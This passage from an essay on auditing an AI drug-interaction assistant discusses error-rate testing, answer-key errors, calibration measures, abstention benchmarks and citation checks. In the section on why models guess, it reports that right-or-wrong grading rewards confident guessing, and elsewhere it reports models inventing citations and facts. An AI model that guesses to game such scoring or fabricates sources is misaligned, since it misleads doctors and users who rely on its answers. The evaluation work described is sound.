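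The class of rare pairs could be divided further. Perhaps the assistant gets 10% of them wrong when the reference work has an entry for the pair and 60% wrong when it has none. Dividing until the class contained only this question would give the trivial result that Beebe's critics warned about, but his rule suggests a practical place to stop. The auditor can stop when further division no longer changes the error rate, or when too few test questions are left to tell. It also seems sensible to prefer classes that a user can recognise in advance, because a doctor can use an error rate only if she can tell that it applies to her question.

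The profile makes the choice of process type explicit but doesn't solve the generality problem. Conee and Feldman could fairly object that stipulating a type gives no reason to think that this type, rather than another, determines whether a belief is justified. That matters less for an audit than for a theory of justification, since the auditor can report error rates for several classes and let readers use the one that fits their case. Making the choice explicit is still useful because if a vendor that advertises a 1% error rate has to state the profile, the clinic can see that the vendor counted only common pairs.

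The assessor must also choose a time period. The philosopher Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so the reliability of believing the forecast depends on which years one counts. A new version of a language model or a change to its search software can suddenly alter the error rate. Zhao again settles the choice by stipulation. A claim should specify the version of the service it covers and list the changes that call for a new assessment.

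### How much testing a claim needs

In practice, an auditor doesn't know the error rates and has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose the hospital wants to claim that the assistant's error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% and the questions were independent, the probability of n correct answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so after 299 questions without an error, the auditor can claim an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

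This means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true, which would also depend on how plausible it was beforehand. The same calculation for other claims gives:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Questions needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 |
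| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Error rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Testing the 1% claim takes 473 questions if one error is allowed. The auditor has to set the number of questions and allowed errors before starting, because adding questions until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems. The assistant in the illustration, which has an error rate of 3.2% on the wards, would have about one chance in 17,000 of answering 299 questions without an error.

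The calculation assumes that the test questions come from the operational profile. A random sample of 299 ward questions would include only about 15 rare pairs, so a clean result would be weak evidence about them. A claim about rare pairs alone would need 299 rare pairs, or nearly 6,000 ward questions picked at random. The auditor can save effort by testing more rare pairs and weighting the results by their real share. Zhao accepts this as long as the auditor knows how likely each kind of question was to be picked and has left no kind out.

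The auditor can easily end up with test results that aren't independent. If she takes 30 drug pairs and words each question in about ten ways, she has about 300 questions, but the answers about a given pair may all be right or all be wrong. In the worst case she has only 30 independent results, and a perfect score then supports an error rate below about 10%, not 1%. Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect later answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this by starting a new session for every task, and they warn that their method doesn't fit systems that carry memory between tasks.

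The system also has to stay the same during the test and afterwards, and the auditor has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even then, an estimate that meets the requirement may not be enough. Zhao imagines a customer-support service that must keep its rate of serious failures below 2.5%. The tests give an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the service, though it also doesn't show that the true rate is too high.

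### Errors in the answer key

If an answer key is wrong about one question in a hundred, it can't establish that a system is wrong less often than that. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. Out of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. One of the bad questions mentioned ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in another. The number of bad questions may be higher, because this method misses any question on which all the models agreed with a wrong key.

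For most of the benchmarks, benchmark errors caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. But some failures were real, and on most of the cleaned sets none of the models tested, the leading ones of January 2025, got everything right. Several couldn't work out what "it" referred to in a sentence about someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink". Developers had tended to retire benchmarks once models scored around 95%, assuming that benchmark errors explained nearly all the remaining failures. Newer models may well do better on these questions, but an auditor who wants to support a claim of 99% reliability still needs an answer key that is more than 99% accurate.

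Hospitals rarely have an answer key for the questions their staff actually ask. If a hospital marks the assistant's answers by asking the assistant again, or by asking another copy of the same model, it might catch an occasional slip but not a mistake that both copies share. Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne illustrates the problem. Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge reads, without any evidence that it works. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and, trusting it, that the tank is full. After many such observations, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. One diagnosis is that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge, and the hospital's check has much the same flaw. Independent pharmacists would be better graders, although they make mistakes too.

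### The clairvoyant and the evil demon

An auditor who has tested the assistant is better placed than Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, who has no evidence that his power works. Norman's case is therefore an objection to the view that reliability justifies an answer even if nobody has tested for it, but not to relying on tested systems. Suppose the hospital had installed an assistant without any checks and it happened to be very reliable. Simple reliabilism implies that its answers were justified from the first day, but an auditor could hardly certify that without evidence of its reliability.

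Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief might start out justified but be defeated. He later proposed that people keep mental lists of processes they have found to be reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by which list the process that produced it is on. Clairvoyance resembles processes that most people list as unreliable, so they reject Norman's belief even after hearing that his power is perfectly reliable. This explains people's reactions, but it makes the verdict depend on what they already think of the process. A hospital's list of approved reference works is similar, though ideally it rests on better evidence. Lyons adds the condition that a belief that isn't inferred must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. This rules out a power that Norman recently acquired from radioactive waste.

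The new evil demon problem challenges the reliabilist claim that justification requires reliability. In the thought experiment, people have experiences exactly like ours, but a demon makes all their perceptions false. Their perceptual processes are unreliable, so reliabilism implies that their beliefs are unjustified, yet they seem to have the same evidence as we do. In a hospital version, someone swaps entries between drugs in the electronic reference work overnight. The assistant searches and copies as carefully as before, but many of its answers are now wrong.

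Juan Comesaña responds that "reliable" has two readings here. Perception is reliable relative to our world but unreliable relative to the demon's. Other reliabilists count only what a process does under normal conditions, though they have yet to explain exactly which conditions are normal. An auditor can use an operational profile instead, because it includes the conditions of use. She can report that the assistant was reliable under the conditions in which the hospital had tested it, and that those conditions didn't hold that night. The doctors may be blameless for trusting it, as some philosophers say of the demon's victims, but its answers still weren't safe to rely on that night.

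### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that a single egregious error can be enough to stop treating an algorithm as reliable, even if such errors are too rare to change its overall success rate. He called them statistically insignificant but serious errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch because its navigation software could not convert a 64-bit number to 16 bits. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. In the hospital, the equivalent would be an assistant that gives doctors 9,999 correct answers and then one that wrongly lists a lethal drug combination as safe.

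Durán defends reliabilism by setting out what to do after such an error, depending on its cause:

- If the error may be random, run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, it may have been bad luck, and the algorithm can keep its standing.
- If conditions have changed, as when people began to wear masks in front of face-recognition cameras, suspend judgment until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the software.
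- If the grounds for calling the algorithm reliable were wrong and better ones are available, switch to those and revise the verdict. Durán would replace facial measurements with theories of crime in this way.
- If the assessors overlooked something altogether, leave it to the relevant community to find the gap through checking and debate. NarxCare, a program that scores patients for drug misuse, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, and a look at her medical history could have cleared this up.

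The rerun test works badly for language models. A model that calls a lethal pair safe in one run out of fifty will probably give the right answer on the rerun, so the auditor would attribute the error to bad luck. But a 2% chance of a fatal answer is a stable property of the system, and a failure probability is meant to measure it. The test also can't be applied to Ariane 5, because nobody can relaunch the rocket to see whether it fails again. Durán accepts this when a reviewer raises it, and treats the rocket as a case of wrong grounds instead. All four conditions also apply only after an error has happened. Durán concedes that they probably won't cover every case, and adds that Humphreys seems to expect more certainty than any theory of justification can provide.

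A better reply, at least for an audit, is to count serious failures separately. The limit in Zhao's customer-support claim applies only to failures above a stated severity. The hospital could likewise accept an overall error rate of a few percent, as long as the assistant calls a dangerous pair safe in fewer than one question in 10,000. This approach accounts for Humphreys's point that the quality of errors matters as well as their number, without treating every system that has ever made a grave mistake as worthless.

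To support that limit at 95% confidence, the hospital would need to test the system on about 30,000 independent questions without a single serious failure, using an answer key good enough to mark them. Random questions from ordinary use reveal rare errors slowly, so testers search for them deliberately. If the hospital can't run a test of that size and has no other strong evidence, the auditor should report that the claim is unsupported, even if the system's average performance is good.

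## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The error rates in the hospital illustration describe thousands of answers, but a doctor reads one answer at a time. If the assistant gave a reliable confidence level with each answer, the doctor could act on the confident ones and check the rest. The auditor should therefore also test whether the confidence levels are reliable. A single answer given as "95% sure" is either right or wrong, so the auditor has to collect many such answers and count how many are correct.

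### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Weather forecasting is the standard comparison. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that a minimal requirement is for a forecaster's average prediction to match the share of days on which it rains. In 1982, the statistician A. P. Dawid set the stricter requirement that, for every value t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t.

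The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|, summed over all bins

Suppose the hospital assistant answers 1,000 ward questions with the error rates used earlier and states 99% confidence for common drug pairs, 98% for uncommon pairs and 90% for rare ones.

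| Type of pair | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Adds to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 700 | 693 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Uncommon | 98% | 250 | 240 | 96% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rare | 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 | 1.0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 968 | 96.8% | | 1.5 |

The assistant gets rare pairs wrong three times as often as its stated confidence implies, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 1.5 percentage points. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice. This would put 98% and 99% in the same bin, where overconfidence about one kind of question can cancel out underconfidence about another.

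The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the system states confidence c and its real chance of being right is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero when c equals p, so a system can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. For a rare pair, where p is 70%, stating 90% gives an expected score of 0.25 and stating 70% gives 0.21. The remaining 0.21 reflects how uncertain the answer is, and only a better way of telling good answers from bad ones can lower it.

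### Calibrated and no help to the doctor

Suppose the assistant prints "96.8% sure" under every answer. On the wards, 96.8% of its answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. It also passes Dawid's test, since it only ever states one value. But doctors see the same figure for a rare pair as for a common one, so they can't use it to tell which answers to check.

This assistant lacks discrimination, the tendency to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. One measure of discrimination is the AUC, also used in the face-classifier example. Here it is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The next table compares three versions of the assistant that give the same answers but state different confidence. It uses the clinic from the earlier illustration, where half the questions are about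 rare pairs.

| Stated confidence (common / uncommon / rare) | AUC, wards | ECE, wards | Brier, wards | ECE, clinic | Brier, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.8% for everything | 0.50 | 0 | 0.031 | 13.2 points | 0.155 |
| 99% / 98% / 90% | 0.80 | 1.5 points | 0.029 | 10.6 points | 0.139 |
| 99% / 96% / 70% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.119 |

On the wards, the assistant that states 96.8% confidence in every answer has a better ECE than the one that is somewhat overconfident but warns about rare pairs. The second assistant has the better Brier score, but only by 0.002, because rare pairs are one question in twenty. An auditor who looked only at ward averages could easily miss the difference.

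The clinic columns show why calibration within groups matters. The third assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy for each type of pair, so it stays calibrated when the mix of questions changes. The uniform 96.8% was right only for the ward's mix and is 13 points too high at the clinic.

An auditor therefore has to check calibration separately for different groups of questions, and choosing the groups raises the generality problem again. If the error rate for rare pairs depends on whether the reference work has an entry, then saying "70% sure" about every rare pair ignores differences in accuracy, just as saying "96.8% sure" about everything does.

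### Why models guess

A system can also express low confidence by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is the better policy however small p is. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains made-up facts.

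They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels, leaving p > t. So answering pays only when the probability of being right exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.)

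The rule can reverse a ranking. On the 1,000 ward questions, an assistant that answers everything gets 968 right and 32 wrong, while one that declines all rare pairs gets 933 right and 17 wrong. The first ranks higher under ordinary grading, by 968 points to 933. With a target of 90%, the first scores 680 and the second 780. The second scores higher only because it can identify which questions are risky. An assistant with 96.8% confidence in every answer would answer every question at a target of 90% and none at 97%.

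The proposal also lets auditors test calibration without requiring the system to state its confidence as a number. They can ask the same questions under several confidence targets and check whether the system abstains more as the target rises, and whether its remaining answers are accurate enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it.

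The scheme penalizes all errors equally, whether a wrong dose or a wrong publication date, and it doesn't account for hedged answers or clarifying questions. Kalai and colleagues also didn't train models under both kinds of grading to compare the results. Their argument that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's models this scoring explains.

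*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces false statements to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the distribution of its training text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the resulting model should make up at least about 20% of the birthdays it states. This result depends on the model being calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining tends to produce. Errors aren't inevitable in a finished product, because a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never make anything up. OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors work, likewise concludes in its summary of the paper that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can abstain.

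A drug interaction that appears in one case report may be a fact of this kind. The hospital could have the model search a reference work, and according to Kalai and colleagues, search reduces such errors. But right-or-wrong grading in training still rewards the model for guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

To measure calibration, an auditor needs a confidence figure for each answer. The four common ways to get one can give different figures for the same answer.

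The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or word fragments. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 (2023) show good calibration on such questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. The method is less clear for free text because the model divides its probability among the many ways of phrasing an answer, such as "safe to combine" and "no known interaction", which may mean the same thing to a doctor. The vendor also may not release the probabilities.

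Auditors can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models to evaluate their own answers, and Şenol and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as moderately correlated with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues also showed that models can learn to predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But stated numbers don't mean the same thing in every model. Şenol and colleagues told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they had given no substantive answer. Depending on the model, they reported exactly 0 after about 7% to 80% of abstentions. Most of the models tended to report 1 instead, while two usually gave values such as 0.95, perhaps because the number reflected confidence in the decision to decline. If so, an auditor who averaged these figures with the rest would mix confidence in an answer with confidence in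 declining to give one.

Most users see confidence expressed in hedging words, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". To compute an ECE from these, the auditor has to decide what probability each phrase conveys, and different readers may decide differently. Hedges are also hard to detect automatically. In a study by Şenol and colleagues, two people sorted 560 answers into abstentions, hedged answers, and unhedged right and wrong answers, and they agreed closely (κ = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study's rule-based software agreed much less well with the final human labels (κ = 0.41) and was particularly poor at recognising hedges.

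Finally, the auditor can ask the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong, so the disagreement showed that the model was guessing. Repeated questions would reveal a mistake less clearly if the model made it every time. When they asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", ten attempts all gave either 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1.

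The confidence shown on the doctor's screen is what matters to the hospital. If the vendor demonstrates good calibration using token probabilities, but the product shows only the words "generally considered safe", the vendor hasn't tested the calibration of what the doctor reads.

### "I believe" and "I know"

Words such as "believe" and "know" also convey confidence, and there is evidence that older models handled them badly. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested fifteen models, including members of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. They built the questions from 500 true sentences from ten fields and a slightly altered, false version of each.

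One task required no knowledge of the subject. For example, the user wrote that they believed cracking their knuckles would give them arthritis, then asked whether they believed it. The correct answer is yes, but GPT-4o replied that this could not be determined. The models confirmed that the user held the stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief belonged to someone else, the models confirmed that the person held it 80.7% of the time.

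That gap suggests that the models could represent a false belief, at least in the third person. Plausibly, a false statement from the user triggered their habit of correcting it, which interfered with answering the question. Whatever the cause, their answers depended on who held the belief, which should have made no difference. Suzgun and colleagues also found that the models checked statements more accurately when the wording included "I know" (92.1%) than when it had no such marker (85.7%).

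These models are now old, and their scores don't show how models from late 2026 would perform. The test is still easy to repeat. The hospital's auditor could enter the same drug pair as a plain question, as something the doctor believes, and as something the doctor knows, then check whether the answer or the hedging changes. The auditor should also not assume that the assistant has stronger grounds when it writes "I know" than when it writes "I believe".

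### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions across many fields, scored with a penalty for wrong answers but not for refusals. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes the results. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

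When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three leading models scored above 0. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about half of all questions, and Grok 4 to about two in five. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate of the spring 2026 models, at 57%, but its score was 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26.

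Scores have risen since. In a later edition of the results, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43, and Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Those figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and left only about 9% without a full answer, so when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. This may be a reasonable policy under a 50% target, since about three quarters of the answers it gave were right. A hospital that wanted a 95% target would need to test the model with instructions that set that target.

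MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in that edition, at 1%. A system that refused every question would have an even lower rate, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, which isn't comparable with the earlier edition, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%.

Şenol and colleagues built a test of 3,000 questions that models should mostly decline to answer. The questions fall into four equal groups: invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and documents with the requested value blacked out. They collected answers from 14 models in August 2026 and gave each model three scores between 0 and 1. The first, restraint, is the share of answers that abstain or hedge. The second is the share that avoid an unhedged falsehood. The third is 1 minus the expected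 calibration error, calculated only on unhedged answers. A weighted total, which they call the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

| Model | Restraint | Calibration on unhedged answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

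Models that declined to answer more often were not reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most often, but on the questions it did answer, its confidence matched its accuracy only moderately well. GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly everything and had the second-best calibration of the 14 models. Users of Claude 4.5 Haiku therefore get fewer falsehoods, but GPT-5.4-mini's confidence is a better guide to which answers to check. With so few models, Şenol and colleagues can't rule out a moderate link between declining to answer and calibration.

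The blacked-out documents are closest to the hospital assistant's situation, since the assistant reads an entry and should admit when the entry doesn't cover the question. Models correctly declined to answer 96.6% of these questions, and when the researchers restored the missing value, they answered 99.2% correctly. But a model's rank on invented things was a poor predictor of its rank on documents. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things and eleventh on documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth and first. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that refuses to invent drugs will also notice a gap in an entry.

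These scores warrant some caution. The test excluded responses for which the model used a reasoning mode, so it doesn't cover the way many people now use the strongest models. A system that refused everything would get the maximum score for restraint. The labelling software also underestimated restraint by about 14 points compared with human labels, though by less for the Claude models than for others. When the researchers recalculated the totals for a sample with human labels, the four Claude models still ranked in the top four, but in a different order.

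### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version of January 2026, asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and reasoning, to admit when it doesn't know, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, told models to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond their knowledge. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

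An auditor can use the measures above to check whether a model meets the request for calibrated uncertainty. It is much harder to check whether a model conveys the confidence it has, because the auditor must first determine that confidence, and token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated sampling may give different figures. A model that conveys its confidence accurately could still mislead the doctor if it were overconfident about rare drug pairs.

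OpenAI's ranking departs from right-or-wrong grading by placing giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but it provides only an order. If a confident right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, the order is the same whether a confident wrong answer loses a ninth of a point or 99 points. The first penalty would justify answering at any confidence above 10%, and the second only above 99%. The hospital has to choose the threshold itself, based on how much a wrong answer would harm its patients.

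## Evidence: whether the sources support the claim

If the hospital assistant is well calibrated and states 95% confidence that two drugs are safe together, the doctor knows how far to trust the answer but has nothing to check it against. If the assistant also shows the reference entry it found, she can read it and judge for herself. Evidentialists think justification depends entirely on the evidence a believer has.

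In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that believing, disbelieving or suspending judgment about a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. For example, our evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks is even or odd, so we should suspend judgment. An assistant with no evidence either way about a pair of drugs should likewise abstain.

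On this view, it doesn't matter how carefully someone gathered the evidence. Hilary Kornblith objected to this with the case of a headstrong young physicist who presents a paper and is so absorbed in his success that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really didn't notice the objection, his evidence hasn't changed, so his belief is as justified as before. They see his inattention as a flaw in his character.

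Suppose the assistant searches only an old edition of the reference work, finds no interaction and says there is none. Its answer may fit the evidence it had, but the hospital would still want to know why it didn't open the current edition. An auditor can accept the evidentialist definition and still report separately on whether the search was adequate.

### What counts as a model's evidence

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to "have" evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* describes someone who heard fifteen years ago that the newscaster Mick Stuppagin is unreliable. The memory is still stored, but he can't recall it, and he trusts Mick because most newscasters are reliable. He is not justified in trusting Mick if his evidence includes everything stored in his mind, but he may well be if it includes only what he is thinking about now, or only what he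 could easily recall.

For a language model, the nearest thing to what is before the mind is the context, the text it processes when it produces an answer. This includes the question, any retrieved passages and any tool results. The case for counting the context as evidence is that the model can use all of it, and an auditor with logs can read it. Retrieved text counts only if the software passed it to the model. If a search finds twenty pages and the software passes on extracts from three, the model has only those extracts as evidence from the search. As Romanchuk and Bondar argue, a tool that is only another language model may add no new observation.

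Models correctly answer many questions with nothing in the context except the question. If only the context counts as evidence, a model that answers this way has no evidence that Paris is the capital of France. Evidentialists have a similar problem with people, who seem justified in believing that George Washington was the first US president as soon as they consider it, without consciously recalling any support.

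Evidentialists usually count only what is in the believer's mind as evidence. On this view, the training data is not the model's evidence, even though the model's information came from it, because the data is outside the model and the model can't consult it again. That leaves the information in the model's parameters, which *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls parametric knowledge.

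Counting knowledge stored in a model's parameters as evidence would be like counting a person's stored beliefs as evidence. However, the encyclopedia distinguishes evidence from abilities. The ability to recognise complex shapes gives a person evidence she would otherwise lack, but isn't itself evidence. Parameters seem to be partly stored information and partly ability, because the same numbers help a model produce both drug facts and grammatical sentences. An audit should probably treat the context as the evidence and assess recall from parameters by its track record.

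### Forgotten evidence

People also believe many things whose sources they have forgotten. In one of Alvin Goldman's examples, Sally read in a respected newspaper that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Her belief seems justified, although she no longer has the evidence for it. If she had read it in an unreliable tabloid and then forgotten the source, her belief would seem unjustified, even though her present state of mind might be the same.

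Some evidentialists reply that what a person remembers seems true to them, and that this seeming is itself evidence. This makes Sally's belief justified, but it also justifies the belief she got from the tabloid, unless she has evidence against it. On historical theories, which *About Time (and Place and Memory)* describes, whether a belief is justified now can depend directly on the past, including evidence the believer has lost. Preservationism, a related view, holds that when memory preserves a belief, it also preserves the belief's justification. Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, calls this view an unchallenged orthodoxy and argues that it is either false or lacks key support.

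A model that recalls a drug interaction from its parameters is in some ways like Sally, because it retains the claim without a record of the source. The nearest equivalent of "seeming true" is that the model assigns the answer a high probability, but it can also assign a high probability to a myth that people often repeat. On a historical theory, an auditor would need to know whether the model learned the claim from medical journals or forum posts, and she can rarely find out.

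The comparison also fails because preservationism applies to beliefs that were justified when the person formed them. Sally had good reason to trust the newspaper, but the assistant's claim may never have been justified, since training adjusts a model's parameters to predict its training text whether or not anyone had good grounds for writing it. Selecting better text helps, but the auditor would then need evidence about how developers selected it. It is easier to have the assistant look up the interaction again, as Sally could do with broccoli.

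### From an answer to a score

When an answer comes with sources, an auditor can check whether they support it. In 2021, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed a standard definition of this relation, called attribution. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader who understood the statement in context would agree that it holds "according to the source". The definition doesn't require the source to be right, so an attributable statement can still be false.

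The auditor first splits the answer into single claims that make sense on their own. She has to keep any conditions attached, because "safe together at low doses" doesn't mean the same as "safe together". She then finds the passage each citation refers to and judges whether it entails the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant. In the hospital illustration, suppose the assistant's answer about drugs A and B contains four claims and five citations.

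| Claim | Cited passage | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are safe to take together | Reference work: no reported interaction in adults with healthy kidneys | Partly supports |
| In a trial, B did not change the blood level of A | Trial report: same level of A with and without B | Entails |
| (same claim) | Leaflet for A: take with food | Irrelevant |
| Patients with kidney disease need no change of dose | Reference work: halve the dose of A in kidney disease | Contradicts |
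| A can cause drowsiness | Leaflet for A: may cause drowsiness | Entails |

Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages fully support, here two out of four, or 50%. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claims, here two out of five, or 40%. An auditor who also counted partial support would get 75% and 60%, so auditors have to state which rule they used. A fifth claim with no citation would lower recall but not precision.

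Neither figure shows which claims matter. The assistant could raise both by adding well-sourced remarks about drowsiness, while the contradicted claim about kidney disease could still harm a patient. The auditor should separately report the claims that bear on the doctor's decision. Even perfect scores would not establish that the assistant used the cited passages to produce its answer.

It can also be unclear when evidence supports a claim. On one standard account, a person's evidence supports a proposition if it makes the proposition more likely true than not. Goldman objected with the example of a detective who has gathered facts that make it overwhelmingly likely that Jones committed the crime, but who can't follow the complex statistical argument connecting those facts to Jones's guilt. It seems wrong to call the detective's belief that Jones did it justified. A citation to a large table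 of trial data could leave the doctor in the same position. Under Rashkin's test, which depends on what an ordinary reader would agree to, such a citation would not count unless the assistant also explained how the data supports the claim.

Researchers have built programs that automate these checks. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues, used a second model to judge whether the cited passages entailed each statement. A citation counted towards precision only if the statement was fully supported and the citation either supported it alone or was needed alongside the others. On one set of open-ended questions, even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support about half the time. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published the same year, split biographies into short facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT at the time.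 Because FActScore checks answers against a chosen reference rather than their own citations, it can assess answers that cite nothing.

### What citation audits have found

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health information, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes it doesn't show even that.

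Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports a test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec and a specific source article for each. Of the 839 links he received, only 311 led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. An auditor who checked only the working links would report a success rate of 46%, but the rate for all links was 17%.

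The references that models give for medical answers have similar problems. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* examined the references models gave with their exam answers. In one test of GPT-5, about 62% of citations to journal articles were fully verifiable, compared with 36% of citations to books.

Invented references have also appeared in court filings and accepted research papers. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed hundreds of court decisions involving material invented by AI. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.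 These counts don't give an error rate for the models, since nobody knows how many filings and papers used AI and cited only real sources.

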